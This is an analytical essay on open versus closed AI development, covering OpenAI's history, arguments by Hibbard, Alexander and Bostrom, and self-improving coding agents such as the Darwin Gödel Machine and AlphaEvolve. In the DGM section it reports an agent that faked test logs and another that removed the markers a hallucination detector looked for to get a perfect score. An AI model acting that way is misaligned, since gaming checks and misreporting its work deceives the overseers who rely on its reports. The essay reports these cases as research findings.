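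OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Fortune (2019) reported in October that the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and that Altman expected to need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. It also reported that many rival laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not have to pay market rates for server time.

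These events count against the 2005 essay's claim that resources matter less as tools improve. OpenAI had excellent researchers, good tools and complete freedom to share its work, and its founders still concluded that they could not reach the frontier on donations.

In February 2019, a month before it created the for-profit arm, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI sold access to the next model, GPT-3, but did not release the model itself. When it introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety.

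The need for money does not by itself explain this secrecy. A company can publish its research and still make a profit, as Google did when its staff described the transformer in 2017. But a company that rents out a model has an obvious reason to keep the weights private, since customers could otherwise run the model without paying. OpenAI said it took investors' money to pay for compute, and the link from that investment to secrecy is a reasonable inference. Either concern for safety or the pursuit of profit could have led OpenAI to keep GPT-4's weights private, so the decision doesn't show which motive mattered more.

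Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024), and OpenAI responded by publishing the "Yup" email. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI had already removed the cap on investors' profits in an October 2025 restructuring, and Semafor reported that the verdict cleared the way for it to sell shares to the public.

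### Open weights in 2025, rented models in 2026

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as nearly equal on reasoning tests to o4-mini, a small proprietary model that OpenAI sold access to at the time. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. The licence lets anyone change the models and sell the result. But OpenAI did not release the training data or code, and it trained the models using techniques drawn from its most advanced internal models.

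OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing an open model were mostly commercial. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, quoted in Willison (2025), said that customers wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep control of their data. According to Fortune (2025), Brockman told reporters that the company saw an open model as "complementary to the other products that we release". OpenAI also wanted capable open models to come from the United States, probably with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek in mind.

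A company can withdraw a model it rents out but cannot recall downloaded weights, which a malicious user can train further to remove their safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore trained versions of it on biology and cybersecurity data until they no longer refused dangerous requests, then measured what they could do. Even with OpenAI's own training methods, these versions stayed below the level that the company classes as high risk. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. The test is good evidence about one model and the training methods of 2025, but attackers can keep the weights and try better methods later.

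By contrast, OpenAI's most capable model of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, did reach one of the company's danger thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that OpenAI placed stricter limits on access to some of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Customers rent the model at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one).

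OpenAI lists nine announcements under "Release" between July and early November 2026, and describes none of them as an open-weight model. They include free access to its best models for 100,000 academic researchers and a version of GPT-6 for ChatGPT users around the world. Many people can therefore use the results, but only OpenAI can change the model, which is close to what Sutskever had in mind in 2016. OpenAI keeps both the revenue from its models and the advantage of using them to help build their successors, which a later section describes.

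### Hibbard's case for openness and Alexander's case against it

Whether this change made the world safer depends on arguments older than OpenAI. In *Open Source AI*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the people who design and fund an advanced AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, because its effects will reach everyone. People who act for others can serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to make their decisions visible. Hibbard wanted the law to recognise AI designers as humanity's agents and require them to be transparent, including by making their designs open source.

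Hibbard also thought that many readers would find more errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would remain friendly to people as it changed itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world, and Hibbard added that friendly intentions are of little use unless the AI can carry them out there. If no proof is possible, the next best protection is to let as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if a proof is possible, publication would still help, because mathematicians often find mistakes in published proofs. Hibbard supported his political argument, that openness encourages cooperation, with the example of his own open-source software for displaying scientific data. Its users had been more generous than he expected, though he admitted that this evidence was anecdotal.

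OpenAI's history supports the argument about agents better than the argument about code. The public learned of Sutskever's email eight years after he wrote it, and only because of a lawsuit. The founders could have corrected the misunderstanding by disclosing their intentions, without releasing any software.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him a large enough lead to finish his tests. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests. Open publication therefore means "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

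The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that AI is difficult to control, so a powerful one may pursue something its makers never intended and resist correction. The second is a hard takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for anyone to test it at each stage. Alexander pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. He thought AI might likewise need a few basic principles and then just more hardware. He agreed that openness would make sense if progress were slow and control easy, because it would prevent anyone from gaining too much power as the sole owner of AI.

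Hibbard had already answered part of this. He expected gradual progress up to human-level AI, so that people would get used to talking computers and household robots and start to debate what was coming. Even after that, he thought, an AI might need years or decades to learn from the world before its intelligence grew explosively. His forecast about the period before human-level AI has held up fairly well, as the public has been using chatbots since 2022, but that is little evidence about what happens afterwards. He also expected democratic governments to win any race because they controlled far greater technological resources than anyone else. This now looks doubtful because private companies own the largest clusters of AI chips.

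On misuse, Hibbard argued that competent, well-meaning people should build better AIs than malicious people do, and that the good AIs should restrain the bad ones. Altman gave nearly the same answer when Levy asked him about helping "Dr. Evil". Alexander replied that they were worrying about the wrong thing. He was more afraid of a superhuman AI that nobody could control than of a villain who could control one, and he thought more AIs would not necessarily fix that.

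Alexander also compared developing AI openly to sending every household instructions for an unstable nuclear bomb. Hibbard thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison because they are useful only for killing and harming people, which gives the elites who control them reasons not to use them. A small group could use AI selfishly and become more powerful without destroying anything, so he thought secrecy would be more dangerous with AI than with bombs.

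Neither man discussed the cost of compute, which makes Alexander's worry about a careless individual apply much more strongly to open weights than to open science. Somebody who reads a published training method still has to pay for the training, and if a frontier model costs billions, only a large company or a government can afford it. Downloading finished weights avoids that cost, and anyone with one large GPU can run gpt-oss-120b.

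### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) considered the effects of openness in stages. He generally used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. In the short run, this spreads existing techniques to more users at almost no cost. He expected the effect to be positive but small, because most leading developers were already publishing a great deal.

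Over a longer period, openness can also reduce investment, because a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it and may do less research. But some incentives would remain. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory finds it easier to hire them, which was Sutskever's point. A company may also give away one product to increase demand for another, which is close to how Brockman described gpt-oss. Bostrom's best guess was that a single laboratory choosing to be more open would speed up progress, but that the effect of a rule forcing everyone to be open was unclear.

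His main concern was the final stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be near the front. A leader that needs six more months to build and test a control mechanism can take that time if it is two years ahead, but in a close race it would have to give up first place to do so, possibly to a less careful developer. It would face the same choice if the safety mechanism made its AI run a hundred times slower. A larger field is also more likely to include a reckless team. For example, if each of n teams independently had a hypothetical 5% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 14% for three teams and 64% for twenty.

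Bostrom doubted Altman and Hibbard's hope that a large number of AIs would protect people. Open development makes it easier for laboratories to use the same code, so their AIs might all share the same flaw. Competition among AIs also might not help humans. Bostrom noted that competition among modern humans did little for the other human-like species that once lived alongside them.

Openness has an uncertain effect on who wins the race to build an AI. Bostrom gives a deliberately simple model in which an AI requires k separate ideas and each researcher finds each idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, one researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is therefore (q/p)ᵏ times as likely as the individual to have all k ideas. If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, q/p is about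 6.6, so the group's advantage is about 6.6 to 1 when the AI needs one idea and about 290 to 1 when it needs three. If everyone publishes and only one of the three ideas is still missing, the advantage falls to about 6.6 to 1.

Openness therefore helps small groups when ideas are scarce. When compute is scarce, sharing ideas leaves compute as the main difference between competitors, which favors whoever can afford the most. OpenAI's 2017 calculation suggests that compute was the scarce resource for its founders, and that free access to everyone's algorithms would not have been enough.

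Bostrom also saw a long-run benefit in openness, similar to Hibbard's argument about many readers. He argued that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about ability, because ability is easier to test, so outsiders should be especially useful for finding safety problems. His conclusions varied with the kind of openness.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment | Main reason |
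|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Beneficial early, risky near advanced AI | Early work would have spread anyway, but late releases tighten the race |
| Safety methods | Clearly good, if they reveal little else | More developers can control their systems |
| Abilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may hurry |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

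Whether openness is better also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress and widely shared benefits matter most to people alive now, some of whom might otherwise die before superintelligence arrives. For anyone who gives future generations equal weight, the risk of a catastrophe during the race to build it matters more, which counts against openness near the end of that race.

A laboratory could try to gain the benefits of both open and proprietary development by starting open and closing later, as OpenAI did. Bostrom pointed out in 2016 that this weakens one of the main reasons to favour openness, which is to stop a small group from monopolising AI, because a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing anything.

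### The argument from concentration of power

The computer scientist and investor David Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, makes the same complaint about today's open weights. Companies release the code that runs a model but keep the code and data that built it, and they promise nothing about their next model. He calls this kind of openness "a favor". On misuse, Siegel concedes that a research paper only describes an ability, while software provides it. He replies that closed models also leak and that users find ways around their safeguards, so we should compare the danger an open model adds with the danger that already exists. This test is sensible, but the result depends on the model. The gpt-oss models did well in OpenAI's version of it, whereas releasing the weights of a model like Astra would probably add much more danger.

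Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He objects that safety has become a reason to let a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and on what. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. He also argues that safety comes from correcting errors, so more researchers need access to the most advanced systems.

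Alexander answered this in 2015 by arguing that governments can break up a monopoly, and that even a world run by Google would be much better than human extinction. That comparison is hard to dispute if secrecy reduces the risk of extinction. But secrecy helps in the way Bostrom described only if it gives a careful developer a substantial lead and the developer uses that lead to work on safety. OpenAI has kept its main models private for years without getting far ahead of Anthropic and Google. When competitors are this close, secrecy concentrates power in a few companies without giving any of them much extra time for safety work.

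Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and industry to pay for an open research commons with its own frontier-scale compute, where scientists from many institutions could work without joining a private laboratory. He does not propose that private laboratories publish everything. He admits that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes the shortage would push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that those companies overlook.

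## The Darwin Gödel Machine, open code that runs on rented models

Researchers who can't afford to train a frontier model can still improve the scaffold around one. In May 2025, a team from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Japanese company Sakana AI published a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, along with its code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports that the agent raised its score on a standard programming benchmark from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. Other groups have since built on the code. The team could change everything in the agent except the language models that did the programming, which belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

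### From proof to trial and error

The name comes from the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 in *Goedel Machines*. This program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. While one part of the program acts in the world, another part, the proof searcher, looks for a proof that a change to the code would increase the program's expected reward. The proof has to account for the reward lost to time spent searching. Once the searcher finds a proof, the program makes the change. It can even replace the proof searcher this way, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. Schmidhuber showed that such rewrites are optimal, within the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel found on what a formal system can prove.

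Useful proofs of this kind are almost impossible to find. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the developer trained the underlying model, so even this seemingly obvious improvement may help one agent and hinder another. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore makes the change first, then measures whether the new version solves more programming problems. This is much more practical, but a test score is weaker evidence than a proof. A bad change can survive through luck, or because the test doesn't measure what the change damaged.

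### One round of the search

The search starts from a single agent, a short Python program that connects a language model to two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and edits files, though only a whole file at a time. The model is frozen, so the search changes the scaffold Σ and never the weights θ. Each round has five steps.

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
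2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and a few of the best agents go on to a longer test.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

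The agent therefore relies on o1 to diagnose its faults. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't diagnose itself. On one of the two benchmarks, they also gave o1 the hidden tests that decide whether a task counts as solved, which could have let answers leak into the agents' code. They read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

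The choice of parent depends on an agent's score α, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and on the number n of its children that can still edit code. Each agent gets a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children yet has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05. The search thus prefers strong agents but keeps returning to weaker ones that it has neglected.

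### What 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, with one new agent per round. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages, and most of the exercises require writing a solution in a single file. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

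These gains came from ordinary engineering changes. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single piece of text. It began checking whether its proposed fix was empty or changed only test files, and trying again if so. Later versions wrote several solutions and had a model choose the best. The resulting agent performed about as well as OpenHands, the best open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best closed systems still did better.

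Two comparison runs help separate the causes of DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. In one, the starting agent made all the edits, so improved agents never did the editing. That run reached 39.0%. In the other, the program kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, and reached 23.0%. A search with an unchanging editor therefore gained 19 of the 30 points, and self-improvement in the strict sense added the other 11. The archive made a larger difference. At rounds 4 and 56, agents on the path to the final winner scored lower than their parents. A variant that always chose the highest scorer as parent finished at 39.7%.

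Extra spending may explain part of even those 11 points. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while each comparison run cost about $10,000. Testing probably accounted for most of the $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and about half of the 80 children could still edit code, so testing those 41 or so agents would cost around $14,000. Testing on Polyglot was far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini. The team ran the search three times on Polyglot, and scores on the 50-task sample averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

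These results are from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of the best systems. Its problems come from public projects, so newer models may have been trained on them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that a fairly small open-weight model in a plain scaffold solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample before any self-improvement.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes cases in which an agent wrote a fake log showing that its tests had passed, when it had never run them, and then relied on the log as if it were real. The researchers had DGM try to fix this fault, using a score that detected invented tool use. Some versions reduced it, but another got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change. This gives some support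 to Hibbard's view that visible code makes errors easier to find, but the developers found the problem themselves and would have had the same records in a private project.

### What was open and what was not

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* GitHub page provides the search program, the starting agent and a link to all the model output from the experiments. An outsider could change more of the system than the agent could.

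| Part of the system | Could the agent change it? | Could an outsider change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow of the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for diagnosing failures | No | Yes |
| Archive and rule for choosing parents | No | Yes |
| Choice of benchmark | No | Yes |
| Weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and o1 | No | No, but an outsider could rent a different model |

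The last row limits the value of the others. The setup instructions ask for access keys to paid accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the published program can't run the original experiment without them. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat that experiment exactly. Providers also restrict what customers may do with their models, which a later section covers. Zhang and colleagues hope that future agents will rewrite the code that trains their own models, but left this out because training takes so much compute and would complicate the system. (A later section describes agents that edit training code on a much smaller scale.)

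Canadian public research funds, a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Futures and a private donor supported the research. Much of the $22,000 presumably went to Anthropic, whose model did both the editing and the test tasks on SWE-bench. The improved scaffold was available to anyone, including the companies that rented out the models.

### Successors built on the code

Other researchers soon modified the parts of DGM that its agents couldn't change. A group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, which includes Schmidhuber, replaced the rule for choosing parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argued that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their system, HGM, rates an agent on its own results pooled with those of all its descendants. If an agent passed 4 of 10 tasks and its two children passed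 15 of 20 between them, DGM would rate the parent at 40%, while HGM would rate it at 19 out of 30, or 63%. HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can abandon a weak agent early.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, DGM's rating of an agent correlated at 0.29 with the best result among that agent's descendants, and HGM's rating correlated at 0.78. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the difference is much smaller, with 0.41 for DGM and 0.51 for HGM. Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of HGM's rating to avoid circularity.

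In a direct comparison from a starting score of 40%, HGM reached 56.7% and DGM 53.3%. The difference is two tasks out of 60, so the saving in time is more impressive, because HGM used 517 hours of allocated processor time and DGM used 1,231. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all their experiments, including the runs of rival methods, partly because they used cheaper models. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, HGM improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%, beating every human-designed agent for the same small model, GPT-5 mini. Because of the concern about leaked problems, they also tested the winning scaffold on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live Lite. It solved 27.0% with a newer small model, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

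Some of DGM's inventors changed the diagnosis step in work done with Meta. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes improvements into one program, which can edit both. This matters most outside programming, where skill at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting code. In one test, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. On papers held back for the final test, the original DGM scored 0%, a version that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, and the new system scored 71%, though the gap between the last two was not statistically significant. Some of the gain was trivial, since the starting agent scored zero only because it didn't answer in the required format.

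Improving agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics could also produce better graders of mathematical proofs, a subject new to them, while the original improving agent typically made no progress. The new system did about as well as DGM on Polyglot, but still used frozen, closed models and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parents. The team published its code and logs under a licence that forbids commercial use, so the release is not open source in the usual sense.

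In August 2026 Liu and colleagues introduced the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), which changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. DGM and HGM show the agent one failed attempt. MGM can instead show it another agent's attempt at the task it failed, or two of its own attempts at different tasks to reveal a recurring weakness. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MGM raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% in about 40 hours, while HGM reached 77.9% with the same number of tests. The experiments covered few independent runs, so the exact size of MGM's lead is uncertain.

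Ren and colleagues also include Live-SWE-Agent in this line of work. It changes its own tools while working on a problem, instead of running a long search beforehand.

These successors reused and improved DGM's search method more than the agents it had found. HGM's experiments restarted from a version of DGM's simple starting agent, which made comparisons fair but discarded the improvements from DGM's two-week run. Anyone is free to continue from the best agent in the archive, but whether that is worth the money depends on how much of the improvement remains when the model changes.

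### A better scaffold or a better model

Zhang and colleagues put new models into the original and evolved scaffolds and found that improvements the search had made with one model also helped others. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the original. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%.

The same tests show how much a rented model contributes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after each change of model. HGM's figures are for SWE-bench Lite problems that its search had not used, and MGM's are for 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

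| Experiment and change of model | Original scaffold, first model | Evolved scaffold, first model | Original scaffold, second model | Evolved scaffold, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench: Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| DGM on full Polyglot: o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.2 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| DGM on full Polyglot: o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2 | 30.7 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
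| HGM: GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 | 34.8 | 40.1 | – | 48.8 |
| MGM: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3 | 78.3 | 45.0 | 75.0 |

On Polyglot, switching to a better model raised the score more than the whole search did. Eighty rounds of editing the scaffold raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the edits, scored 32.0% with the unedited scaffold. The evolved scaffold raised Claude's score by only 1.3 points, or about three of the 225 problems. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but a gain that small could easily be chance.

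HGM also gained more from a stronger model than from its search. Its long search added 5.3 points on the unseen problems, and replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 then added another 8.7. Before that search, HGM's agent had only a command tool, yet with GPT-5 mini it solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than DGM's evolved agent had solved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different samples of tasks and different time limits, but a cheap model released a few months after DGM seems to have helped roughly as much as DGM's $22,000 search.

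On SWE-bench, by contrast, switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the original scaffold's score, but it raised the evolved scaffold's score by 9.5 points. This is probably because the original editing tool made the model rewrite a whole file to change one line. That would matter much more in a large existing project than in a Polyglot exercise, where the agent mostly writes one new file. MGM's results are stronger evidence that a new model is not enough. The original scaffold did much worse with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with the smaller Qwen model, and the evolved scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 30 points.

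A better rented model can therefore raise the score more than many rounds of editing, but only if the scaffold lets the model use its ability. Editing helps most when it removes an obstacle, and DGM's inventors deliberately started with a very simple agent that left many obstacles to remove. Scaffold improvements also don't always carry over to harder work. When Liu and colleagues took scaffolds evolved on Polyglot and tried them on the harder SWE-bench Pro, MGM's raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, but HGM's lowered it to 13.3%.

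Transfer means an open project can publish a scaffold once and benefit again whenever a stronger model comes on the market. The 2005 essay was right that outsiders would use their freedom to improve shared code. Within about fifteen months, researchers in several countries had improved DGM's choice of parents, its diagnosis and its use of evidence, without a frontier lab's budget. But a company can use the same scaffolds with a model it has not yet released, while the open project must wait for the release and pay the company's price.

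Open weights remove the fee and the risk that the owner will withdraw the model. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen on eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, with support from publicly funded German computing centres. Their 40-hour Polyglot run used about 320 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. They were also free to retrain the model, but MGM edited only the scaffold. The model's ability still came from the company that had paid to train it.

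## AlphaEvolve and its open-source copies

In May 2025, the month the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and error. The Darwin Gödel Machine used rented models to write its code, whereas Google owns its models, designs the chips that train them and runs the data centres that house the chips, so it can search for improvements in all three. Google described AlphaEvolve's method in detail but did not release the code. A programmer released an open-source version six days after the announcement, and by autumn open versions were beating AlphaEvolve's published scores on some shared problems.

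### How the search works

AlphaEvolve modifies a program that its user supplies, rather than its own scaffold. The user marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change and writes the evaluator, which runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in *AlphaEvolve*. A controller takes a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others that might supply ideas. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with any background from the user, such as equations or research papers. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and the text to replace it with. The controller applies the edits, the evaluator scores the result, and promising programs go into the database, where they may become parents.

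The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast, which let the search try many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. The evaluator can save compute by running easy tests first and rejecting programs that do badly on them. Novikov and colleagues thought it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, because the search needs only thousands of attempts. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, needed millions and could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines.

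AlphaEvolve can also improve some of its own instructions. The model suggests additions to the prompt, and these evolve in a second database. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the results got worse when the researchers switched this feature off, used only a small model, or made every attempt start from the original program.

The more important loop involves Gemini's training. If AlphaEvolve speeds up the code that trains Gemini, Google can train the next Gemini for less and then use that model to propose further edits. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the scaffold Σ, whereas AlphaEvolve can make the next set of weights θ cheaper to produce. Google's staff remain part of this loop because they choose what to optimise and what to put into use.

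### New mathematics and savings at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. Google put these results in a public notebook, so anyone can check and use them.

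The savings in Google's own computing came from separate projects. One concerned Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, and then nobody can use the memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the machines available for each job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The new rule gives the machine a score of

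−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalise an uneven fit. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.1 and scores about −9, because the job would leave it with 36 gigabytes of memory and almost no processor to go with them.

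The search tested candidate rules on a simulator of Google's data centres, and the researchers then checked the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. Once in use everywhere, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (14 May 2025) adds that the rule had been running for more than a year.

AlphaEvolve also sped up Gemini's training by improving a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. It splits a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tiles, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The rule does not change the arithmetic,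 so the speedup did not come from the new multiplication methods.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if the speedup cut total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of it. Even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. As a compute multiplier, the actual gain is 1.01, and Google would need 69 such discoveries to halve the cost of training (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). The saving in staff time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel had taken engineers several months, and that AlphaEvolve did it in days.

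AlphaEvolve also sped up Google's version of FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing a central step in transformers, by 32% in one configuration. It found unnecessary bits to remove from a TPU circuit, though Google's ordinary design software independently found them at a later stage.

### What Google has reported since

That December, when Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) repeated the figures for data centres and Gemini training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published on 7 May, gives the fullest update. By then Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs. In two days it had found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra writing to storage in Spanner, one of Google's large databases, by 20%, and helped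 to reduce the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or for the share of computing recovered, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the 1% saving was the first of many or one of the largest.

On 9 July 2026 Google began selling AlphaEvolve to any Google Cloud customer. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the customer supplies a starting program and runs the evaluator on its own machines. Google's service sends candidate programs, and the customer returns their scores. The customer can therefore keep its test data private, and Google keeps the search software and the models private.

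Some customers have made larger gains than Google's 1%. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after the service tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Google's engineers had probably already found most of the easy improvements to Gemini's training code, while a company with fewer specialists may have more left to find. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had not disclosed the price, and that every example involved a number to optimise, such as warehouse travel distance or chip area.

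### The open versions

Asankhaya Sharma created the code repository for OpenEvolve on 15 May 2025, one day after Google's announcement, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. The launch post, *OpenEvolve* (2025), followed on 20 May. OpenEvolve has the same four main parts as AlphaEvolve and uses the same comments to mark the code that the search may edit. Its Apache 2.0 licence is open-source but not copyleft.

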